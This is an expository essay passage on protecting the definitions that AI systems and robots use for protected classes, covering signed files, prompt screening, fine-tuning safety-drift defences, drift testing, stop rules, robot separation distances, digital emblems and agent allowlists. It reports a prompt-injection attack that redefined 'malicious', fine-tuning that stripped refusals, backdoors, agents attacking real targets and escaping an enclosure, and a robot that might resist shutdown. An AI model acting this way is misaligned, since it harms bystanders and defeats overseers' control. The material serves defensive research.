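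The same reasoning can find a class that can have no members. Suppose lines 3 and 4 instead read "Every night worker is a human" and "Every night worker is a piece of equipment". Combined with lines 1 and 2, they mean that nothing can be a night worker, so a rule against striking night workers would protect nobody. For each class, a program assumes that the class has one member and looks for a contradiction. This check would miss the deletion of every entry in a class, because the class could still have members, but counting the entries before and after each change would detect it.

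Neither check detects an omission. If nobody entered worker 17 as a human, line 4 contradicts nothing. Similarly, a statement that no building is both a school and a military facility could have exposed the Minab entry only if the same database had also listed the building as a school.

A definition can also be consistent but wrong. The Solarian accent test would pass both checks because it puts each visitor in exactly one class and the Solarians themselves qualify as human.

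### Signed versions and reviewed changes

A digital signature protects a definition from people who have no authority to change it. The person responsible for the file containing the definition uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's contents. Before loading the file, the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. If an intruder has changed even one character, the check fails.

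The signature check passes if the intruder has stolen the secret key, or if its owner signs a narrowed definition, as the Solarians could have done. An attacker could also reinstall an old file with a valid signature, so the machine should refuse any version older than the one it has. An outdated label also keeps its valid signature, so the drone company's table would pass the check every morning after the school moved into the carpet shop. An expiry date on each entry would at least make someone review it.

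Review covers changes made by people who have authority to make them. A reviewer who compares only the wording can miss the effect of a small edit, such as adding four words to change "people on the payroll" to "people on the payroll with an active badge". If a program applies both versions to the current records and lists everyone whose class changes, the reviewer might see the names of 40 people on sick leave. The list would show whom the edit adds or removes among people in the records, but it would not include the lorry driver, who has never been in them.

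Developers can also sign the file that holds a trained model. The signature shows that nobody has altered the model's parameters since signing, but not that the model learned a sound definition of a person.

### An ontology that screens prompts

A signed definition may not help if a run-time instruction can override it. *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm* (Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, 2025) describes PromptShield, which compares a user's prompt with an ontology of approved prompts. If the prompt matches one, the system replaces both the user's prompt and the developer's standing instructions with versions written by an expert. Otherwise it rejects the prompt.

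In a test of this method, GPT-4o classified 493 events from Amazon cloud logs as malicious or legitimate. The simulated attack added text to the standing instructions stating, among other things, that errors caused by invalid input were not malicious. The instruction to raise an alert about malicious connections stayed the same, so the attack changed only the definition of "malicious".

The model then labelled almost every malicious event as legitimate. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.76 to 0.24. With PromptShield, the score was 0.93.

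Some of that improvement must come from better wording, since the score was well above the 0.76 that the ordinary prompt achieved with no attack. The expert's prompt defined a malicious event in much more detail. Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia did not test that prompt without the shield, so it is unknown how much the shield itself contributed. The expert's prompt also kept the attacker's clause about invalid input, which happened to agree with how they had labelled the data. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a false clause got through. PromptShield defends against instructions that redefine a class, but it would pass on any error in the ontology's own prompts.

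### Limits on how far a model may drift

In a learned definition there are no lines to compare, so many defences limit how much a model can change during fine-tuning. A common approach adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the model's internal activity on a given input, h₀ is the original model's activity on the same input, and λ sets how strict the limit is. The assumption is that a concept will survive if the model's representations change only a little.

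In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples while limiting how far its representations drifted. Between training steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35, but the share of responses that a separate moderation model judged harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless tasks caused more drift than this. Limiting changes to the model's parameters also failed. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original parameters fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%.

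The distance a model's activity has moved from its starting point does not show the direction of the change. In two dimensions, the points (35, 0) and (0, 35) are equally far from the origin but almost 50 units from each other. A language model's activity has thousands of dimensions, so training has far more room to change what the model does without increasing that distance. Lu and colleagues also restricted fine-tuning to a narrow, randomly chosen set of parameter changes. The model regained its harmful capabilities in every trial, which suggests that a defence cannot work just by identifying and blocking a few harmful directions.

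For the same reason, a drift limit is a poor safeguard for a protected class. In the care-robot example, the pattern for a patient under a blanket only has to move far enough for the robot to classify the patient as bedding, which might hardly change the average drift over all inputs. All the patterns could also shift a long way together without changing which things the robot counts as patients.

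However, the experiment measured harmful answers, not class membership. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its concept of harm largely intact, so a rise in the harmful score does not establish that any definition changed.

### Anchoring the final layer

Lu and colleagues propose constraining only the model's final hidden state, the last pattern of internal activity before it chooses the next word or word fragment. They call the method Safety Bottleneck Regularization. It uses a few harmful requests, called anchors, and penalises the model when its final state on those requests moves away from the original model's:

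total loss = task loss + (λ/K) Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where x₁ to x_K are the anchors. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final state with a fixed vector for that word. Training can find many internal routes to a harmful answer, but all of them pass through this state. If the state stays close to the original on a harmful request, words of refusal should keep the highest scores.

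The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10 per cent of the data. The average harmful score was 70.7 without a defence and 5.7 with eight anchors, while average task performance stayed at about 78 per cent. Three defences that act on the model's parameters, gradients or internal representations left harmful scores between 52 and 63. The harmful score depended heavily on which layer the researchers constrained. It was 76.8 at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer.

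Even one randomly chosen anchor cut the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful requests clustering together in the model's representations. Harmful requests that were not in the training data averaged 2.5 units from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. The method also worked against a backdoor, reducing the harmful score with the trigger present from 65.7 to 4.7.

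Anchoring preserves the original model's behavior, including its mistakes. It also works only if the company controls the fine-tuning, as it does when customers fine-tune models on its servers but not when they download a copy. For protected classes, the main gap is that the anchors are harmful requests, which do not prevent fine-tuning from changing whom the model counts as a person.

Lu and colleagues tested only harmful requests. Developers could also try using descriptions of people as anchors, for instance by holding the model's final state steady when it reads about workers in different clothes and postures. One anchor might not be enough, because a kneeling fruit picker and a child in a wheelchair may be much further apart in the model's representation than two requests for help with a crime.

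### Constraining weights and activity together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a defence should constrain both a model's weights (its parameters) and its internal activity. If a layer multiplies incoming activity h by a weight W, its output can change because either one changes. With W = 2 and h = 3, the output is 6. Holding the weight fixed while the activity rises to 4 gives 8, and holding the activity fixed while the weight rises to 3 gives 9. For small changes, the general formula is approximately

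change in output ≈ W₀Δh + ΔW h₀,

leaving out the layer's activation function and the product of the two changes.

Their method restricts weight updates so that they barely change a layer's output for a set of known harmful prompts. It also penalises changes in features linked to refusal. The researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both parts protect the model's response to particular inputs instead of limiting its total drift, which may explain why the method works better than the limits that Lu and colleagues tested.

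The table gives average harmful scores after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks.

| Model | No defence | Best of five other defences | Coupled constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42.2 | 19.7 | 10.1 |

Accuracy on the tasks was about the same as with no defence. Peng and colleagues say their method consistently achieves the lowest harmful scores, which is true of these averages but not of every test. On the news-classification task, another method scored 18.2 on Mistral, compared with 21.4 for theirs, and 13.2 on Gemma, compared with 14.2. Their method also protected less well when half of the training examples were harmful. Llama-2's harmful score then reached 30.8, still below the 82.0 it reached with no defence.

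Either constraint alone did better than most of the other defences. The formula shows that a single constraint cannot guarantee a stable output, but it may still work in practice.

These results are hard to compare with Lu and colleagues' 5.7 because the models and training data differ. Both methods hold the model to its earlier behaviour on harmful prompts, so they would keep a definition of a protected class that was wrong from the start and could miss a new error about people who don't appear in those prompts.

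### Connecting harmfulness to refusal

Even a stable concept of harm offers no protection if the model stops acting on it. HARC, a training method from Chua and colleagues, makes a model's harmfulness signal and its refusal signal rise together. For a harmful prompt, training adds the loss

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where the two p values measure how closely the model's activity matches its directions for harmfulness and refusal, and m is a target. With an invented target of 0.5, a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For a harmless prompt, training pushes both signals down to zero or below.

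HARC applies similar penalties to the start of the model's answer. Chua and colleagues found that a model often represents content as harmful while writing it, even when it did not represent the request as harmful.

Across four kinds of attack that reword or disguise a request, the average success rate fell from 43.0 to 9.2 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's refusal rate on a benchmark of harmless requests also fell, from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent. Another method, RepBend, lowered the attack success rate further, to 7.8 per cent on Llama and 1.9 per cent on Qwen, but it made Llama refuse 88 per cent of the harmless requests and Qwen refuse all of them.

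HARC was much less effective against CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a programming task. The attack's success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent on Llama and from 41.7 to 34 per cent on Qwen. The disguised requests barely activated the harmfulness direction, so training had little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that HARC amplifies a signal the model already has and cannot create one.

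A narrowed definition of a person would probably cause the same failure. If a model represents workers in orange suits as mannequins, an instruction to drive a loader through them may produce no harmfulness signal, and HARC would have nothing to connect to refusal. If the definition wrongly includes machines, HARC could make the model more likely to refuse to switch one off. HARC is a remedy for cases where the concept is sound but no longer affects behaviour. Even then the remedy is fragile, since further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it in a separate test.

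### The same questions before and after

Developers can also let a model change and then test whether its definition has shifted. They give the model the same set of cases, already classified by people, before and after each update. Cases near the boundary, such as a person in an animal costume or a shop-window dummy in a hard hat, are the most informative. For a language model, the set should include tasks as well as direct questions, because the models in the category-editing experiments often stated a new category when asked but did not apply it in tasks.

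The number of cases limits what a clean result can show. Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 independent borderline cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent. On a site with 1,000 similar borderline cases, that would still allow about ten errors. If an update made the model misclassify one such case in 1,000, it would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the test without an error (0.999³⁰⁰). Getting the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases.

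The cases must also be independent. If the 300 cases are six photographs each of 50 people, and the model gets each person's six either all right or all wrong, there are effectively 50 cases and the bound rises to 5.8 per cent. The bound also applies only to the kinds of case the developers sampled. A perfect score on photographs of standing adults provides no bound for wheelchair users, and a test that doesn't include a backdoor's trigger would miss the backdoor.

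Existing tools mostly compare how often a model refuses requests, rather than what it counts as a member of a protected class. SafeTune, the software library from Seth and colleagues, averages a model's refusal rates over seven benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. This average can hide a large fall on one benchmark, just as a detector's score across all classes can hide a large fall on one class. Seth and colleagues also caution that the average is not a complete measure of safety, because a model could raise it by refusing indiscriminately, so they separately report refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. A test of a protected class needs a similar check. If the class is people, the test should include mannequins and statues to catch a model that has started calling everything a person.

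### How small a change a test can detect

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a change in its answers after an update could be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this variation before looking for drift. His instrument tests dispositions, such as whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task requires. It does not test class membership, but its design would also suit membership questions.

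The self-interest test has 30 questions, each worded six ways. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In 40 such comparisons, the test wrongly indicated a difference twice, as expected at the 5 per cent significance level. He then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. It was about 3 percentage points for a model that reasons before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for versions that answer directly. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions.

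To produce drift of known strength, he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The drift figures in the table are changes in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last row shows how far an internal measure of power-seeking moved, as a share of how far it moved in the model trained only on harmful advice.

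| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking measure | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At 75 per cent, the model looked unchanged when it reasoned first but had drifted by 30 points when it did not. In a separate run, about 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. If definitions behave the same way, a developer who tests a robot's model only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when the robot has half a second to react. Developers should therefore test the model's answers about who belongs to a protected class with reasoning both on and off.

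The internal measure detected the change even when the model's answers did not show it, but it also responded to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour less acceptable. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting points also differed by 16 per cent of the full shift. A change in the internal measure is therefore a good reason to investigate, but determining whether it is dangerous requires a comparison with a matched harmless fine-tune.

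For a protected class, comparing the relative positions of representations would probably be more useful than measuring their total movement. A developer could check whether the representation of a kneeling fruit picker is still closer to those of other people than to those of bushes. Even this check could miss a change, as the word-grid experiments with shuffled days of the week showed.

### Generating several definitions

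Before-and-after tests require people to know the right answer to each case already. People may not know it after model splintering, when the old examples fit more than one new category. Armstrong and Gorman's remedy is concept extrapolation, in which the system generates several definitions that fit all the known examples but differ on other cases. It then asks its designers which one they meant, or acts in a way that satisfies all of them.

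Armstrong gives the example of a classifier that was supposed to find collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to find chest drains, which doctors use to treat them. Either definition, "collapsed lung" or "chest drain", fitted the training images well. A system that had generated both could have picked out an X-ray of a collapsed lung with no drain and asked whether it counted. Similarly, the orchard robot could show its designers a picture of someone kneeling to find out whether they meant "human figure" or "upright human figure".

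If the designers cannot answer in time, the system can use a compromise. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards under two definitions. Armstrong suggests maximising

R = log(R₁) + log(R₂).

Suppose the system divides 100 units of resources between two definitions, and each unit earns one unit of reward under the definition it goes to and none under the other. If x units go to the first, the system maximises log(x) + log(100 − x). The slope, 1/x − 1/(100 − x), is zero at x = 50, so each definition gets 50. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the rewards, which is 2,500 for an even split, 900 for a split of 90 and 10, and zero if one definition gets nothing. A plain sum of the rewards would be 100 for every split, so maximising it would not discourage the system from neglecting one definition completely.

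The even split does not depend on the units. If the second definition yielded ten times as much value per unit, the formula would gain a constant, log(10), and the best split would still be 50 each. A definition that is easier to satisfy therefore can't take resources away from the other. The result does depend on which definitions the system generates. If it produces three, and two are so similar that the same resources satisfy both, the best split gives two thirds of the total to that pair and one third to the other definition.

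A budget is also a better model for dividing help than for avoiding harm. A robot that divides its nursing time between two definitions of "patient" may do some good under each, but it either runs someone over or doesn't. To satisfy every definition, a protective rule must cover anyone included in at least one of them. This is one way to act when it's unclear which class something belongs to.

Armstrong's examples give better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. An agent pursuing both possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, could have collected the coin on the way, but this result does not test whether a system can generate both goals by itself. Asking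 people to choose between definitions is also easier with an image classifier, which can show them a picture, than with a system whose candidate definitions are too complicated to display.

Concept extrapolation suits definitions that the examples leave open, including those that split when a system refines its categories. It does not help if the examples are wrong. If Lavender's training data did list rescue workers as Hamas operatives, every definition that fitted the data would have included them, so the system would have found no conflict between definitions to refer to its designers.

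## Rules that still protect when the definition is wrong

Some faulty definitions will pass every check, so designers also need rules that limit the harm when this happens. One approach is to treat doubtful cases as protected. Let p be the probability that something is protected, L the cost of harming it and c the cost of a needless stop. If a machine would harm the thing by carrying on, the expected cost of doing so is p × L. The machine should therefore stop when

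p × L > c.

With L = 10,000 and c = 1, the system should stop whenever p is above 0.0001. For things at that threshold, it would stop about 10,000 times for every person it spared. A rule like this, enforced from outside the model, might have restrained Claude Mythos 5, which kept attacking even when it wrote that its target might be real.

A corrupted definition defeats the rule because p comes from the definition. Suppose the building-site machine gives a worker in a reflective suit a p of 0.00001. Then p × L is only 0.1, and the machine drives into him. Raising L to a million would make it stop for him, but no value of L would protect a worker whose p is zero. A planner who trusted the Minab database would have put the chance that the site was a school close to zero.

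Designers could add their own doubt about the definition. Let ε be the probability that the definition is faulty, and q the share of nearby objects that are people. If a faulty definition tells the machine nothing, the corrected probability is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + εq.

With ε = 0.01, q = 0.05 and p = 0, p′ is 0.0005, five times the threshold, so the machine stops for the worker. It also stops for every bucket and cement mixer, because they get the same correction. With this much doubt, the machine in effect follows a class-free rule, which applies to anything it detects.

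Testing could justify a smaller correction, but by the earlier calculation, the tests would need about 30,000 independent cases without an error to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the things a machine classes as equipment are people.

### Protective distances around robots

Factory robots already use rules that don't depend on what class something belongs to. In speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down or stops when something comes within a protective distance. Marvel and Norcross explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that separate sensing systems in the robot's work area do the monitoring. A laser scanner, for example, can trigger a stop without determining whether a person or a trolley has come too close.

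The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out a formula for this distance in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, now incorporates that specification's content. If the person and the robot move at constant speeds until the robot brakes, the ISO/TS 15066 formula becomes

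S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z.

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

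The table uses invented but plausible values. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², and C and Z add up to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
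| Protective distance | 1.40 m | 0.88 m |

The robot could therefore slow to half speed before anything came within 1.4 metres, and stop only if it came within 0.88 metres.

ISO 13855:2024, ISO's more general standard for positioning safeguards, calculates the separation distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, with a minimum of 100 millimetres, according to the trade website Drives and Controls. K is the approach speed, which the standard sets at 2,000 mm/s in some cases, and T is the total stopping time. If T is 0.5 seconds, K × T is 1 metre at that speed, compared with 0.8 metres at walking speed.

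The robot does not have to recognise a person, but someone still has to choose the approach speed in the formula, and that choice depends on an assumption about people. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 metres in half a second, so a distance based on a walking adult would be 0.7 metres too short. The rule also protects only what the sensors detect. A scanner that sweeps at knee height could miss a man lying on the floor.

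Another method, power and force limiting, restricts how hard the robot can hit something. It can protect someone the sensors have missed, but it is unsuitable for jobs that need a heavy, fast arm.

Stopping is not always safe. A University of Hertfordshire researcher notes in Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* that a self-driving car may have to move to avoid a collision, and a care robot may have to catch someone who falls. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes military, law enforcement and medical uses from the scope of the industrial standard, so the standard's distances do not automatically apply to targeting systems or hospital robots.

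### The price of false stops

A class-free rule makes a robot stop for many things that need no protection. If a robot makes 60 needless stops in an eight-hour shift and each lasts 20 seconds, it loses 20 minutes, or about 4 per cent of its working time. If one in 50,000 things that come near it is a person, these stops are wasteful under the earlier cost rule, since p × L is 0.2. The case for making them anyway is that the robot can't be trusted to pick out the one person.

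A manager might exempt pallets to reduce stops. This would reintroduce a class-based rule, and a worker whom the sensor misclassified as a pallet would lose protection. Some exemptions are hard to avoid because robots have to touch the things they handle. The robot in Goseong had to reach for boxes, and the technician it killed was reportedly holding one.

A manager might also switch the protection off. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 99.9 per cent of collisions with people, but staff disable it for a tenth of the robot's working hours. If the risk is the same at all hours, the rule prevents only about 90 per cent. A looser rule that prevents 95 per cent and stays on would do better. Uber similarly gave up some protection to reduce false alarms when it delayed emergency braking by one second.

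### Lists and marks outside the system

If a system has to distinguish between classes, a separate record can still override its definition. A no-strike list does this in military targeting. Suppose a target database wrongly lists five protected buildings as military, and the no-strike list omits one protected building in ten. If the two records' errors are independent, the list would catch 4.5 of the five on average. It would catch none if both came from the same outdated records, as could have happened with the school in Minab.

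People who run a protected place usually know more about its current use than a distant analyst does. A red cross on a hospital roof lets them tell an attacker this directly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem to do the same for medical and humanitarian computer systems. Philippe Stoll of the ICRC acknowledges in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the emblem cannot prevent an attack, but says attackers could no longer claim ignorance. He also says that programs now carry out many attacks, and Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that this makes machine-readable marks more important.

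According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after almost four years of consultations. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes how it works. A hospital could, for example, use ADEM to mark its patient-records server.

1. The hospital creates an emblem, a short statement that gives the server's internet address and the dates between which the emblem is valid, and signs it with a secret key.
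2. An authority, such as the health ministry, signs an endorsement stating that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem may last.
3. Someone who is considering an attack on the server retrieves both documents. Their software checks the signatures and dates, and whether the emblem stays within the endorsement's limits.
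4. The software grades the result. The highest grade requires an endorsement signed with a key that the person checking already trusts.

Organisations must also link their main keys to entries in public certificate logs, so they cannot later deny having used a key. Linker's example emblem lasts about 31 days.

Linker sets no fixed rule for whose keys to trust, but suggests that a military unit might trust those of its own state and allies. A hospital on the other side that only its own government endorses would then get a lower grade, although it is the hospital most likely to need the emblem. An endorsement from a neutral organisation could help, since the design lets non-governmental organisations act as authorities.

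The attacker must be able to check for an emblem without the target noticing. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Emblems* that the emblem would otherwise work as an intrusion alarm, so armed forces would avoid checking for it. This secrecy makes it harder to hold attackers responsible afterwards. A hospital might be able to prove that its emblem was available during an attack, but not that the attacker read it.

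### Standards in late 2026

The digital emblem was still a prototype, not a standard, in late 2026. The ICRC presented it on 9 July and expects testing and refinement to take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. In November, a conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an "outstanding case" of international cooperation, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

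The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, lists three documents to complete in strict order: requirements, an architecture and a protocol. The group planned a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025, but according to the IETF, they were still a draft in July 2026 and were the only document the group had adopted. Proposals for the later stages, including Linker's, came from individuals rather than the group. A limited search found no later change.

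The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives January 2028 as the target date for its technical report in *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would also have to write the digital emblem into the law of war. They could amend an annex to the First Additional Protocol or negotiate a new protocol. Swissinfo describes negotiating a new protocol as the longer and more complex option.

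Part of the delay came from a dispute over the protected class. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that the work was postponed at an IETF meeting in Dublin because participants disagreed about how narrow the group of beneficiaries should be.

### False emblems and missing ones

A valid signature shows who issued an emblem, but not that the server is used only for protected purposes. An army could put its own software on a marked hospital server. Linker's format also lets one emblem cover every address under a domain name, so an emblem for a whole health ministry might cover an office that supplies the army. And if a hospital gives up an internet address three days into an emblem's 31-day term, the emblem could protect the next user of that address for another 28 days.

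Misuse of an electronic emblem is harder to document than a red cross painted on an ammunition truck, which anyone can photograph. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a drone might spare a target because of an electronic emblem without its operators finding out. Even if they found out, they might struggle to tell whether the emblem was justified. If armed forces expect frequent cheating, they may stop respecting genuine emblems. Making the emblem part of the law would require states to act against such abuse.

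Missing emblems are probably the bigger problem for a class-based rule. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem, and a hospital may have good reasons not to display one. Fainchtein and colleagues note that an emblem can make an attack more likely, so organisations must be able to remove it without leaving a trace. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC is more optimistic. He told Swissinfo that the red cross made military ambulances safer after 1864, despite fears that it would attract fire.

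Other systems will lack an emblem because the design does not suit them or their owners. The working group's charter requires a domain name, which some equipment doesn't have. Most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos instead of the red cross. The cost is unknown and may be too high for some organisations.

A program that treats every system without an emblem as a lawful target would narrow the protected class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 servers belong to hospitals, and 60 of those have emblems. Then 40 of the 940 servers without emblems, or about 4 per cent, belong to hospitals, which is more than 400 times the threshold of 0.0001. A program can leave a server alone because it has an emblem, but a missing emblem is poor evidence that an attack is lawful.

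An AI agent could also misread a genuine emblem. When Mythos 5 failed to recognise the authorities that vouch for secure connections, it took this as a sign that the internet was simulated. It might dismiss an unfamiliar endorsement for the same reason.

### Permissions an agent cannot edit

A permission enforced outside the model does not depend on how the model interprets its surroundings. In a security test, a gateway could block any connection the agent attempts to a target that is not on a list of allowed machines. Even if the agent treated the whole internet as simulated, it could reach only the machines on the list. This works only if the agent cannot change the list or the gateway.

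If a rule lists the permitted targets instead of the protected machines, forgetting an entry doesn't expose a protected machine. Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, of which 50 are legitimate targets for a security test. A list of the 9,950 protected machines that omits 1 per cent of them exposes about 100. If the rule instead lists the 50 targets and omits two, the test misses those two but no protected machine is exposed.

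The allowed list can also include addresses it shouldn't. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target, so a tester could easily enter the real company's address on the list by mistake. The gateway would then permit the attack every time. Testers who keep running into blocked connections may also add a whole domain to save trouble. An independent reviewer could check who owns each address on the list, and entries could expire when the test ends.

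Even a correct list of permitted addresses does not limit the effects an agent can have through them. If testers allow an agent to use a public software registry, it can publish a malicious package there, and outsiders may install it. Letting the agent download from the registry but not publish to it would prevent this. An agent may also find a flaw in the enclosure itself, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

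A service that an agent contacts can check the agent's authority itself. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer says each grant of authority should record who gave it, who may act, what they may do and whether they may pass it on. A service could hold that record itself, look it up elsewhere or accept a signed credential. An outsider whose service refuses agents without a valid grant has some protection even when the agent's owner has made a mistake. But Eichholtzer, who was discussing government services, said the means of confirming that a particular action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

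Someone must also have the authority to correct the list. If a key grants that authority, a thief could use it, as with a key that identifies an agent's programmers.

### Preserving people's capacity to act

A more ambitious proposal would replace Asimov's laws with a principle called empowerment, which researchers at the University of Hertfordshire have worked on since 2005. An empowered agent can affect its situation and knows that it can. A robot following the principle would try to preserve its own empowerment and people's. According to Scientific American, opening a locked door for someone would increase their empowerment, restraining them would reduce it, and seriously injuring them could remove it.

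The usual mathematical measure is the maximum amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its own later sensor readings. If every action has a predictable outcome, this equals log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can produce. A woman who can reach 16 places has 4 bits. Unlocking a door that leads to another 16 gives her 5 bits, and tying her to a chair leaves her with zero.

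The principle helps with situations that nobody foresaw. A rule against pushing people would stop a robot from pushing a man out of the way of a falling object, but an empowerment robot could push him, because a bruise would limit his options less than being crushed would. Its designers would not need to list every kind of harm in advance.

A robot that preserves people's options would still need a definition of a human, because it has to know whose options to count and what that person can do and sense. The essay does not explain how the robot would identify the person. A robot that used the Solarian accent test would calculate empowerment correctly for Solarians and ignore it for everyone else.

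The designers could apply the principle without defining a protected class by counting the options of everything that can act, but this would produce odd priorities. A machine with 1,024 distinguishable settings would have 10 bits of empowerment, while a bedridden patient with four available actions would have 2. A robot that maximised the total could sacrifice the patient's options to preserve the machine's. An unconscious man would have no empowerment over the next minute, so injuring him would not lower the total unless the robot looked far enough ahead to include his recovery.

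The robot's own empowerment creates another conflict. A person who switches the robot off removes all of its options but may lose few of their own, so a robot that weighted both equally might resist. Giving people's options more weight would reduce this risk, but the robot would then have to distinguish people from machines. The essay concedes that much work remains before the principle produces safe behaviour in every respect.
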